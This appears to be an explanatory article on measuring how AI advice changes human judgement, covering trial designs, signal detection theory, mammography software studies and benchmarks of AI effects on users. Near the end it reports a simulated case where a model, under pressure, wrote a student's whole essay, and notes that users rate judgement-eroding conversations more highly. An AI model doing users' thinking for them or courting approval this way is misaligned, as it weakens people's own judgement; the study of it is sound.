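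*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines four effects that help separate the influence of earlier advice from that of current advice. Suppose four groups of radiologists have each read 100 scans and now read one more.

| AI on the first 100 scans | AI on the next scan | Accuracy on the next scan |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 80% |
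| No | Yes | 88% |
| Yes | Yes | 85% |
| Yes | No | 76% |

The **immediate effect** is what the AI does for someone using it for the first time, here a gain of 8 percentage points (88 − 80). The **habituation effect** is the change from having used it before, a loss of 3 points (85 − 88). These two effects add up to the **global effect** of always having the AI instead of never having it, a gain of 5 points (85 − 80). The **skilling effect** is the difference between people who have just lost the AI and people who never had it, a loss of 4 points (76 − 80). A trial with only the always and never groups would show the 5-point gain, but not that the benefit was shrinking or that unaided accuracy had fallen.

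Deciding at random for each case whether to show the AI can also give the wrong global effect. Suppose an AI is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, and seeing it on every case gradually raises people's agreement with it by 20 points, whether it is right or wrong. In Wang and Baiocchi's model, agreement rises by 10 points if people see the AI on half of the cases. Each extra point of agreement adds 0.8 points of accuracy (0.9 − 0.1), so a long trial would underestimate the benefit of constant use by 8 points. If the AI were usually wrong, the trial would underestimate the harm.

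Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 examined how the effect of the assistance changed with repeated use or persisted after it was removed. They propose a "stepped double wedge" design, in which some people always have the AI, some never do, and others start or stop using it at different times. Researchers can use this design to measure all four effects, but they need many participants. In one set of simulations, the design needed at least about 175 participants to estimate the average global effect more accurately than case-by-case assignment when regular use raised agreement by 20 points, and about 3,700 when it raised agreement by 5 points. The median trial in their review had 89 participants.

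### A study that combines the designs

An ideal study of the radiologist's software would recruit several hundred radiologists and follow them for months. They would first read old scans with known outcomes, without the software. The researchers would then randomly decide who never gets it, who always has it, and who starts or stops using it and when. If colleagues are likely to influence one another, the researchers could randomize whole hospitals instead of individuals.

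In everyday work, the software would show its marks as usual. On a small random share of scans, radiologists would record their own answer before seeing the marks, so that researchers could see their initial answers and test whether asking for them changes how much radiologists rely on the software.

The researchers would plant errors only on old scans, where they can't harm patients. For each scan, they would randomly assign radiologists to see a right mark, a wrong mark or no software output. The errors should be as plausible and as rare as the software's real ones, which means the study needs many readings. If 300 radiologists each read 200 such scans with software output and 2% of the outputs are wrong, the study would collect 1,200 responses to wrong advice, which is enough to compare groups, but only four from each radiologist, which is too few to judge individuals.

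The software would log reading times and opened images for everyone. Only a separate small group would have their eyes tracked and think aloud, because doing so might change how people work. Everyone would also read past scans they had not seen before, without the software, on the day some of them lose access to it and again several weeks later. Before the later test, half of them would be reminded to search each scan as carefully as if they had never had the software. If the reminder brings former users back to the level of people who never had the software, they had mostly stopped looking carefully, but if they still miss more tumours, they have probably lost some skill.

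## What a score of the final output can and cannot reveal

Few hospitals could run a study like that. Most know only how many of their radiologists' final reports were right, which is all a final-output evaluation measures. This score shows whether patients are getting better reports than before and, if the hospital chose at random who got the software, whether the software is the reason. But people who treat an AI's advice very differently can end up with the same score.

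### Two users with the same score

Suppose X and Y answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions with an AI that is right on 80 of them. X copies every recommendation and scores 80%. Y, who would get 70 right alone, answers first and then decides whether to switch to the AI's answer. If Y's errors are independent of the AI's, the results might look like this.

| Before Y decides whether to switch | Questions | Y's final answer is right |
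|---|---|---|
| Both are right | 56 | 56 |
| Only the AI is right | 24 | 17 |
| Only Y is right | 14 | 7 |
| Both are wrong | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 80 |

Y also scores 80%, with a relative AI reliance of 71% (17 of 24) and a relative self-reliance of 50% (7 of 14). X has a relative AI reliance of 100% and a relative self-reliance of 0%.

The two users' scores diverge when the AI's accuracy changes. If an update lowers it to 60% and neither user notices, X scores 60% and Y, with the same habits as before, scores about 69%. If the update instead raises it to 95%, X scores 95% and Y only 88%. Every 10-point change in the AI's accuracy moves X's score by 10 points and Y's by just under 6. If the AI goes offline, Y scores 70%, but the original results don't show how X would do, because X could be an expert who has stopped checking or a beginner who never learned the task.

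A final score can sometimes show how a person used the AI's advice. Someone who clearly beats both the AI's score and their own unaided score must have used the advice selectively. Someone whose score rises and falls with the AI's over several updates is probably copying. An evaluator who has kept the AI's recommendations can learn more by scoring people separately on the questions the AI got right and the ones it got wrong. X was right on all 80 questions the AI got right and none of the 20 it got wrong, while Y was right on 73 and 7.

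Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) split their results this way in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 questions about AI oversight, such as whether a model was lying or an AI agent's plan was unsafe. They took the most common answer among three people as the raters' answer to each question. Some raters worked alone. Others saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, each with a short reason, or worked through a question that Google's Gemini had divided into parts and mostly filled in.

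| Help | Correct, all questions (%) | Change when the model was right (points) | Correct when the model was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers (Sonnet) | 61.7, against 62.5 alone | +7.3 | 20.6, against 36.7 alone |
| Divided question (Gemini) | 64.5, against 62.5 alone | +11.5 | 21.8, against 36.2 alone |

The overall scores changed by at most two points, but the raters who had help corrected far fewer of the models' errors. Someone who looked only at the overall scores would conclude that the help made little difference.

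Shi and colleagues describe these as observational comparisons, so differences between the groups of raters may explain part of the change. They also sorted the questions by the answers the models gave when tested separately, which sometimes differed from the advice raters saw. On some questions, the tested models could search the web but the raters' assistants could not. The pattern is consistent with raters often adopting the models' answers, but the sizes of the changes are uncertain.

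The raters' accuracy on unsafe detailed plans fell from 89.7% without help to 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with divided questions, but their accuracy on safe plans rose. Raters with help had apparently become more willing to judge a plan safe. Averaging accuracy over both kinds of plan would partly hide this change.

### Separating skill from the standard of evidence

Psychologists describe this kind of change with signal detection theory, which separately measures how well people can distinguish two kinds of case and how much evidence they need before they say yes.

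Imagine that every scan gives the radiologist an impression of how suspicious it looks. Scans with cancer look more suspicious on average, but the two kinds overlap. She reports cancer whenever the impression is strong enough to pass her threshold. Her hit rate, H, is the share of cancers she reports, and her false alarm rate, F, is the share of healthy scans she reports as cancer. If the impressions from each kind of scan follow a bell curve of the same width, two formulas recover her skill and her threshold:

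d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so Z(0.5) is 0 and Z(0.84) is about 1. The first quantity, d′ ("d prime"), is sensitivity, the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. It is 0 for someone who can't tell the cases apart. (In medicine, "sensitivity" means the hit rate.) The second quantity, c, is the criterion. It is 0 when the threshold lies halfway between the two curves, positive when the person needs more evidence than that to say yes, and negative when they need less.

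The table compares two radiologists with a d′ of 1.5, each reading 1,000 scans, half of which show cancer.

| Criterion c | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Cancers missed | Healthy patients flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 12.5% | 182 | 63 | 75.6% |
| −0.4 | 87.5% | 36.3% | 63 | 182 | 75.6% |

The two radiologists are equally skilled and accurate, but the second flags almost three times as many healthy patients. If software moved a radiologist from the first row to the second, her accuracy would not change.

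Whether that move would be an improvement depends on how common cancer is and how much harm each error does. The criterion that does the least harm is

best c = ln[(share of healthy scans × harm of a false alarm) ÷ (share of scans with cancer × harm of a miss)] ÷ d′

If half of the scans show cancer and both errors are equally harmful, the best criterion is 0, and the two radiologists are equally far from it. If half of the scans show cancer but a missed cancer is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, the best criterion is about −2.0, and the second radiologist is closer. If only 1% of scans show cancer, as in a screening programme, the best criterion is about 1.1 even with the same difference in harm, and the first radiologist is closer.

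The same method can describe how well people supervise an AI. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as a signal detection task in which the signal is risky or faulty behaviour by the system. A radiologist who is good at telling tumours from scars could still be poor at telling the software's correct marks from its incorrect ones.

### An experiment on evidence thresholds

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used signal detection theory to test whether AI recommendations change how much evidence people need. Their 290 British participants judged whether some of the words in a set of 16 shared a given theme. The sets came from puzzles that contain deliberately misleading words. Each participant judged ten sets with feedback and then ten without.

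A control group had no AI. Three groups saw a yes-or-no recommendation from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. One saw only the recommendation, another also saw an explanation and signs of uncertainty, and the third could also explore other interpretations. A fifth group could explore the evidence and the uncertainty but got no recommendation.

The groups' accuracy did not differ significantly, and neither did their d′. Their thresholds did.

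| Group | Difference in c from the control group |
|---|---|
| Recommendation only | −0.19 |
| Recommendation and explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation and exploration | −0.21 |
| Exploration without a recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

People who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say yes. In the groups that saw a recommendation alone or with an explanation, the amount of evidence needed also fell between the first ten sets and the last ten. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation took the longest, averaging 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation.

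Accuracy may have differed between the groups even though the experiment found no significant difference. Each group had about 58 people, who together gave about 580 answers in the final phase. Even if all those answers were independent, the margin of error on a difference between two groups would be about 5 or 6 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a difference that would matter in a hospital.

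Ten sets are also too few to measure one person's threshold. If five of them contained the theme, a single extra hit would lower that person's c by at least 0.2, which is more than the average effect of seeing a recommendation. Someone who gets all five right has a hit rate of 100%, for which Z is infinite, so researchers have to adjust the figures. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which measured how well people distinguish AI teammates from human ones, used a common correction that adds half a hit and one trial. With this correction, a perfect score gives a d′ of 2.8 on five cases of each kind and 4.7 on 50 of each. Averages over dozens of people are steadier but still somewhat distorted.

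Benk and Miller conclude that the exploratory design preserved people's standards. Its effect was not significantly different from zero, but it also wasn't clearly different from the effect of a plain recommendation. The gap between those two groups is 0.10, which could easily be due to chance if its standard error is about 0.06, like the others in the analysis. The evidence is stronger that recommendations with explanations lowered the threshold more than exploration did.

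The lower criterion may also have been an improvement. The baseline criterion in Benk and Miller's statistical model was a very cautious 1.16. If half of the sets contained the theme and both errors were equally bad, the best criterion would be 0, and the recommendations would have moved people closer to it. For someone with a d′ of 1, a fall from 1.16 to 0.97 would then raise accuracy from about 60% to 62%. Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias", but it is a bias only if people's original criterion was better.

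It is also uncertain whether people's standard of evidence changed. The criterion, which measures that standard, is calculated from final answers, some of which people may have copied from the AI. A person with a d′ of 1 and a criterion of 1.16 says yes to about 25% of the sets with the theme and 5% of those without it. If the AI's errors were evenly divided between the two kinds of set, it said yes to 70% and 30%. If this person copied the AI on a random tenth of the sets and judged the rest as before, the calculated criterion would fall by about 0.17, nearly the whole effect of a plain recommendation. To find out whether the standard itself had changed, researchers would have to calculate the criterion from sets that people judged without a recommendation after they had got used to having one.

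Benk and Miller also write that experts are just as susceptible as novices, because people who knew more about the task had a higher d′ but their threshold was no different. The participants were lay people with varying knowledge of word puzzles, so the result is weak evidence about radiologists.

### When gains and losses cancel out

An AI can also leave a group's average score unchanged by helping some members and hindering others. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) found signs of this in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, which reanalysed a British study of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Fifty professionals had each read the same 180 mammograms, 60 of them with cancer, once with the software and once without. The original researchers had found no significant effect on the share of cancers caught or on false alarms.

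Povyakalo and colleagues sorted the cancers by difficulty, measured as the share of readers who missed them without the software. They sorted the readers by how well they discriminated, measured as hit rate minus false alarm rate, also without the software. With the software, the 44 less discriminating readers' detection rate for the 45 easier cancers rose by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). The six most discriminating readers' detection rate for the 15 difficult cancers fell by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7). These changes amount to roughly 32 more correct readings in the first group and 13 fewer in the second.

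This may be because the software correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only 4 of the 15 difficult ones. A good reader who might have caught a difficult cancer alone may have taken the missing mark as a sign that there was no cancer. Radiologists also caught fewer cancers with the software than without it in two earlier studies by the same group, which used many cancers that the software had failed to mark.

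The reanalysis was exploratory, though, and its most striking result depends on six people and 15 cancers. Povyakalo and colleagues chose the dividing lines after seeing where the effects appeared. The original researchers had looked for a difference between more and less able readers and found no evidence of one.

Luck may also have played a part. The six readers were grouped together because they did well without the software, and some of them had probably been lucky in those readings. They caught 40% of the difficult cancers without the software and about 26% with it. The other 44 caught 29% without it. If the six had only ordinary luck when they used the software, the figures would look much the same. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt this explanation because readers' discriminating ability was only weakly related to how many cancers they caught, but that does not rule it out. A safer analysis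 would use half of the mammograms to sort the readers and the other half to measure the effect of the software.

The same difficulty affects much larger studies. *Study CAD plus digital mammography no better than radiologist alone* summarises a study by Lehman and co-authors, in which 271 American radiologists read more than 625,000 mammograms with or without such software between 2003 and 2009. There was no improvement with the software. The radiologists may have ignored its marks, or the marks may have helped with some cancers and hindered with others. If the marks have no effect, the hospital can save the money, but if they help weaker readers and hinder stronger ones, it could give the software only to the weaker readers.

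### What to record besides the final answer

Each change in a user's judgement calls for a different addition to the score.

| Change in the user | Addition that would detect it | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Copies wrong recommendations | Separate scores for right and wrong advice, and a group that judges the same cases alone | The AI may be wrong mainly on hard cases, unless researchers assign right and wrong advice at random |
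| Can't tell good advice from bad | First answers, recorded before the advice appears | Having to answer first may change how people use the advice |
| Needs less evidence to say yes | Hits and false alarms, counted separately on cases without a recommendation | A few cases per person give unstable thresholds |
| Stops admitting ignorance | An "I don't know" option and confidence ratings | People may decline a question to save effort |
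| Adopts the AI's errors or opinions | New cases, without the AI, of the kind it gets wrong | The effect may fade within minutes |
| Loses skill or gives up sooner | An unaided test after a delay, with a control group | People may secretly use another AI, or not try |

The first three rows mostly require better record-keeping. A hospital that stores its software's marks and learns the outcomes can already separate cases the software got right from those it got wrong, and misses from false alarms. Recording a first answer takes the radiologist a few seconds. An "I don't know" option takes even less time, and *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* needed one to show that people with AI almost stopped using it.

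Assisted work may not show the changes in the last two rows, so measuring them requires cases without the AI, like the final problems in Liu and colleagues' experiments. For example, Y's unaided score could fall from 70% to 60% without lowering Y's assisted score if Y also became better at choosing when to follow the AI. Raees and Papangelis note that studies of reliance rarely measure lost skills or a lost sense of agency.

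Final scores can also miss improvements. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 people estimated the probability that an image belonged to one of two categories. In the first phase, they learned the right answer after each estimate. In the second, they saw an AI's predictions, and in the third, they worked without AI or feedback for a performance-based bonus. One group saw only the AI's category, another saw probabilities that were too cautious, and a third saw corrected versions of those probabilities. Exposure to the overly cautious AI improved people's own calibration, meaning that the probabilities they gave more closely matched how often they were right.

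One possible explanation is that people tend to be overconfident, and seeing an overcautious AI brought their confidence closer to the right level. Some of the improvement may also have come from practice and feedback. A test of people's unaided judgement has to allow for both improvement and decline, because an evaluation that treated every change from their earlier judgement as harm would have misclassified this improvement.

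### If only the results matter

A patient wants the right diagnosis and may not care how the radiologist reached it. If only the diagnosis matters, X and Y are equally good at their job, and X is probably faster.

This argument is strong as long as the AI stays available and accurate, and the hospital needs only answers from its radiologists. It still holds if failures are rare. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time in normal periods and 60% of the time in bad ones. In normal periods, X scores 90% and Y scores about 86%. In bad periods, X scores 60% and Y about 69%. Y has the higher average only if bad periods take up more than a third of the time.

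But even someone who cares only about results should want to know which errors people make. The two radiologists with a d′ of 1.5 had the same accuracy, yet one missed 182 cancers and the other missed 63. Those are different results for patients, but the accuracy score doesn't distinguish them because it counts every error equally. Separate counts of misses and false alarms measure the outcome better.

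How long a failure lasts is also part of the results, and hospital staff who copy the AI may not notice that it is failing. X never disagrees with the AI, so X's rate of disagreement stays at zero when the AI's accuracy drops from 80% to 60%. Y's first answers disagree with the AI on 38 questions in 100 before the drop and 46 after. A supervisor who tracked Y's rate over a few hundred cases would have a reason to check the software before any outcomes were known.

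Y's disagreements are also useful on ordinary days, when the AI is right 80% of the time. Y's final answer then differs from the AI's recommendation on 14 questions in 100, and the AI is wrong on half of them. If a third person who always found the right answer reviewed only those 14, the score would rise from 80% to 87%. X always gives the AI's answer, so the third person would have nothing to review. Most hospitals have no infallible reviewer, but the comparison shows why a hospital that employs someone to catch the AI's errors might prefer Y to X, even though their scores are the same.

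Ibrahim and colleagues argue that overreliance will still matter as AI becomes more accurate, because the remaining errors will be more convincing and so harder to detect, and because people will still have to oversee AI for legal and social reasons. Even if errors become harder to detect, they could also become rare enough to do less damage overall. The second reason is stronger, because if the law requires a person to check an AI, somebody should test whether that person can do it, and the accuracy of their joint output doesn't measure that.

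### Evaluating AI models for their effects on users

Developers usually test a language model by scoring its answers to questions, without involving a user. *Psychological Competence as a Missing Dimension in AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that standard benchmarks largely ignore whether an interaction leaves people better or worse able to think, feel and decide for themselves, and that evaluations should also assess this.

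Ibrahim and colleagues propose replacing a single accept-or-reject measure of reliance on language models with finer ones. An evaluator could count the edits between a user's draft and the final text, compare the meaning of the two sentence by sentence, or follow a conversation to see whether an early suggestion shapes later decisions. These measures can't distinguish a writer who kept the AI's paragraph after checking every claim from one who kept it unread. A writer who completely rewords the AI's argument may also appear not to have relied on it.

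Their second proposal is to judge reliance by what happens to the user, if necessary days or weeks later. They suggest calling it appropriate if the user achieves the desired outcome and overreliance if not. This would let researchers measure reliance on questions without a correct answer, such as career advice. But like counting accepted errors, it would class people as overreliant when they sensibly followed good advice and had bad luck.

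The third proposal is to also record what people do, such as whether they open the sources an AI cites, ask follow-up questions or catch planted errors, and to measure their confidence and how much they learn. This comes closest to measuring the user's own judgement, particularly if people take the learning test without the model. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence so far of widespread harm from overreliance on language models, but attribute this partly to a lack of suitable measures.

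Some evaluators now test how models treat their users. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 809 measures of helpful or harmful behaviour. A separate model played the user in 48,540 six-turn conversations, and another judged the results. The tested models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant evaluations and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1%. They did relatively poorly at preserving users' autonomy and letting them think for themselves.

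In one of these conversations, a simulated student under deadline pressure asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis statement and an outline. The model first asked for the student's own ideas, but when pressed, it wrote the entire essay. It later refused to invent citations. Scoring only the essay would reward the model for writing it, and a check for academic dishonesty might register only the refusal. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues count the conversation as a failure because the model did the student's analytical work.

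The benchmark measures whether a model behaves in ways that experts expect to weaken people's judgement. It can't measure whether people's judgement actually weakens, because its students are simulated and can't lose a skill. On the four measures that several experts reviewed, pairs of experts gave the same verdict between 44% and 73% of the time, and they agreed least on whether a model had properly supported learning. The AI judge matched the majority of experts in 83% of cases. Every model failed every time on one group of measures about intruding on users' planning, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say they need to check the scoring before blaming the models.

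Records of real conversations avoid the need for artificial users. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai for signs that they could distort users' beliefs, replace their values or lead them to act against those values. For example, the model sometimes wrote complete personal messages that users appeared to send word for word. Users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential for these harms, so a developer who relied on the ratings could favour behaviour that puts people's judgement at risk. The records show what people read and how they reacted, but not what they could have decided alone or whether they changed afterwards.

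The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studies people directly and lists human influence among its current research areas. Gausen's *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* describes AISI's experiments on persuasion, deception and emotional attachment, which involved nearly 100,000 participants. Participants followed over time sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less. In December 2025, AISI published a large study in *Science* of how conversational AI persuades people. This work measures changes in opinions and feelings, which are part of a person's own judgement, but it doesn't test whether people can still read a scan or find an error in code.

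It is hard to say how many developers run such tests themselves. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing models, along with 248 later sources, and found that developers' reporting on social impact was sparse and often superficial. But they studied properties of the models, such as bias, privacy and environmental impact, and deliberately left out effects on people, such as trust, because those depend on how a model is used.

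A developer could test for such effects before replacing one version of an assistant with another. The developer would randomly assign volunteers to the two versions, let them use the assistant for a few weeks, and then give everyone the same test without it. If scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, about 400 people per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. A third group without the assistant would show whether both versions had changed people's unaided performance.
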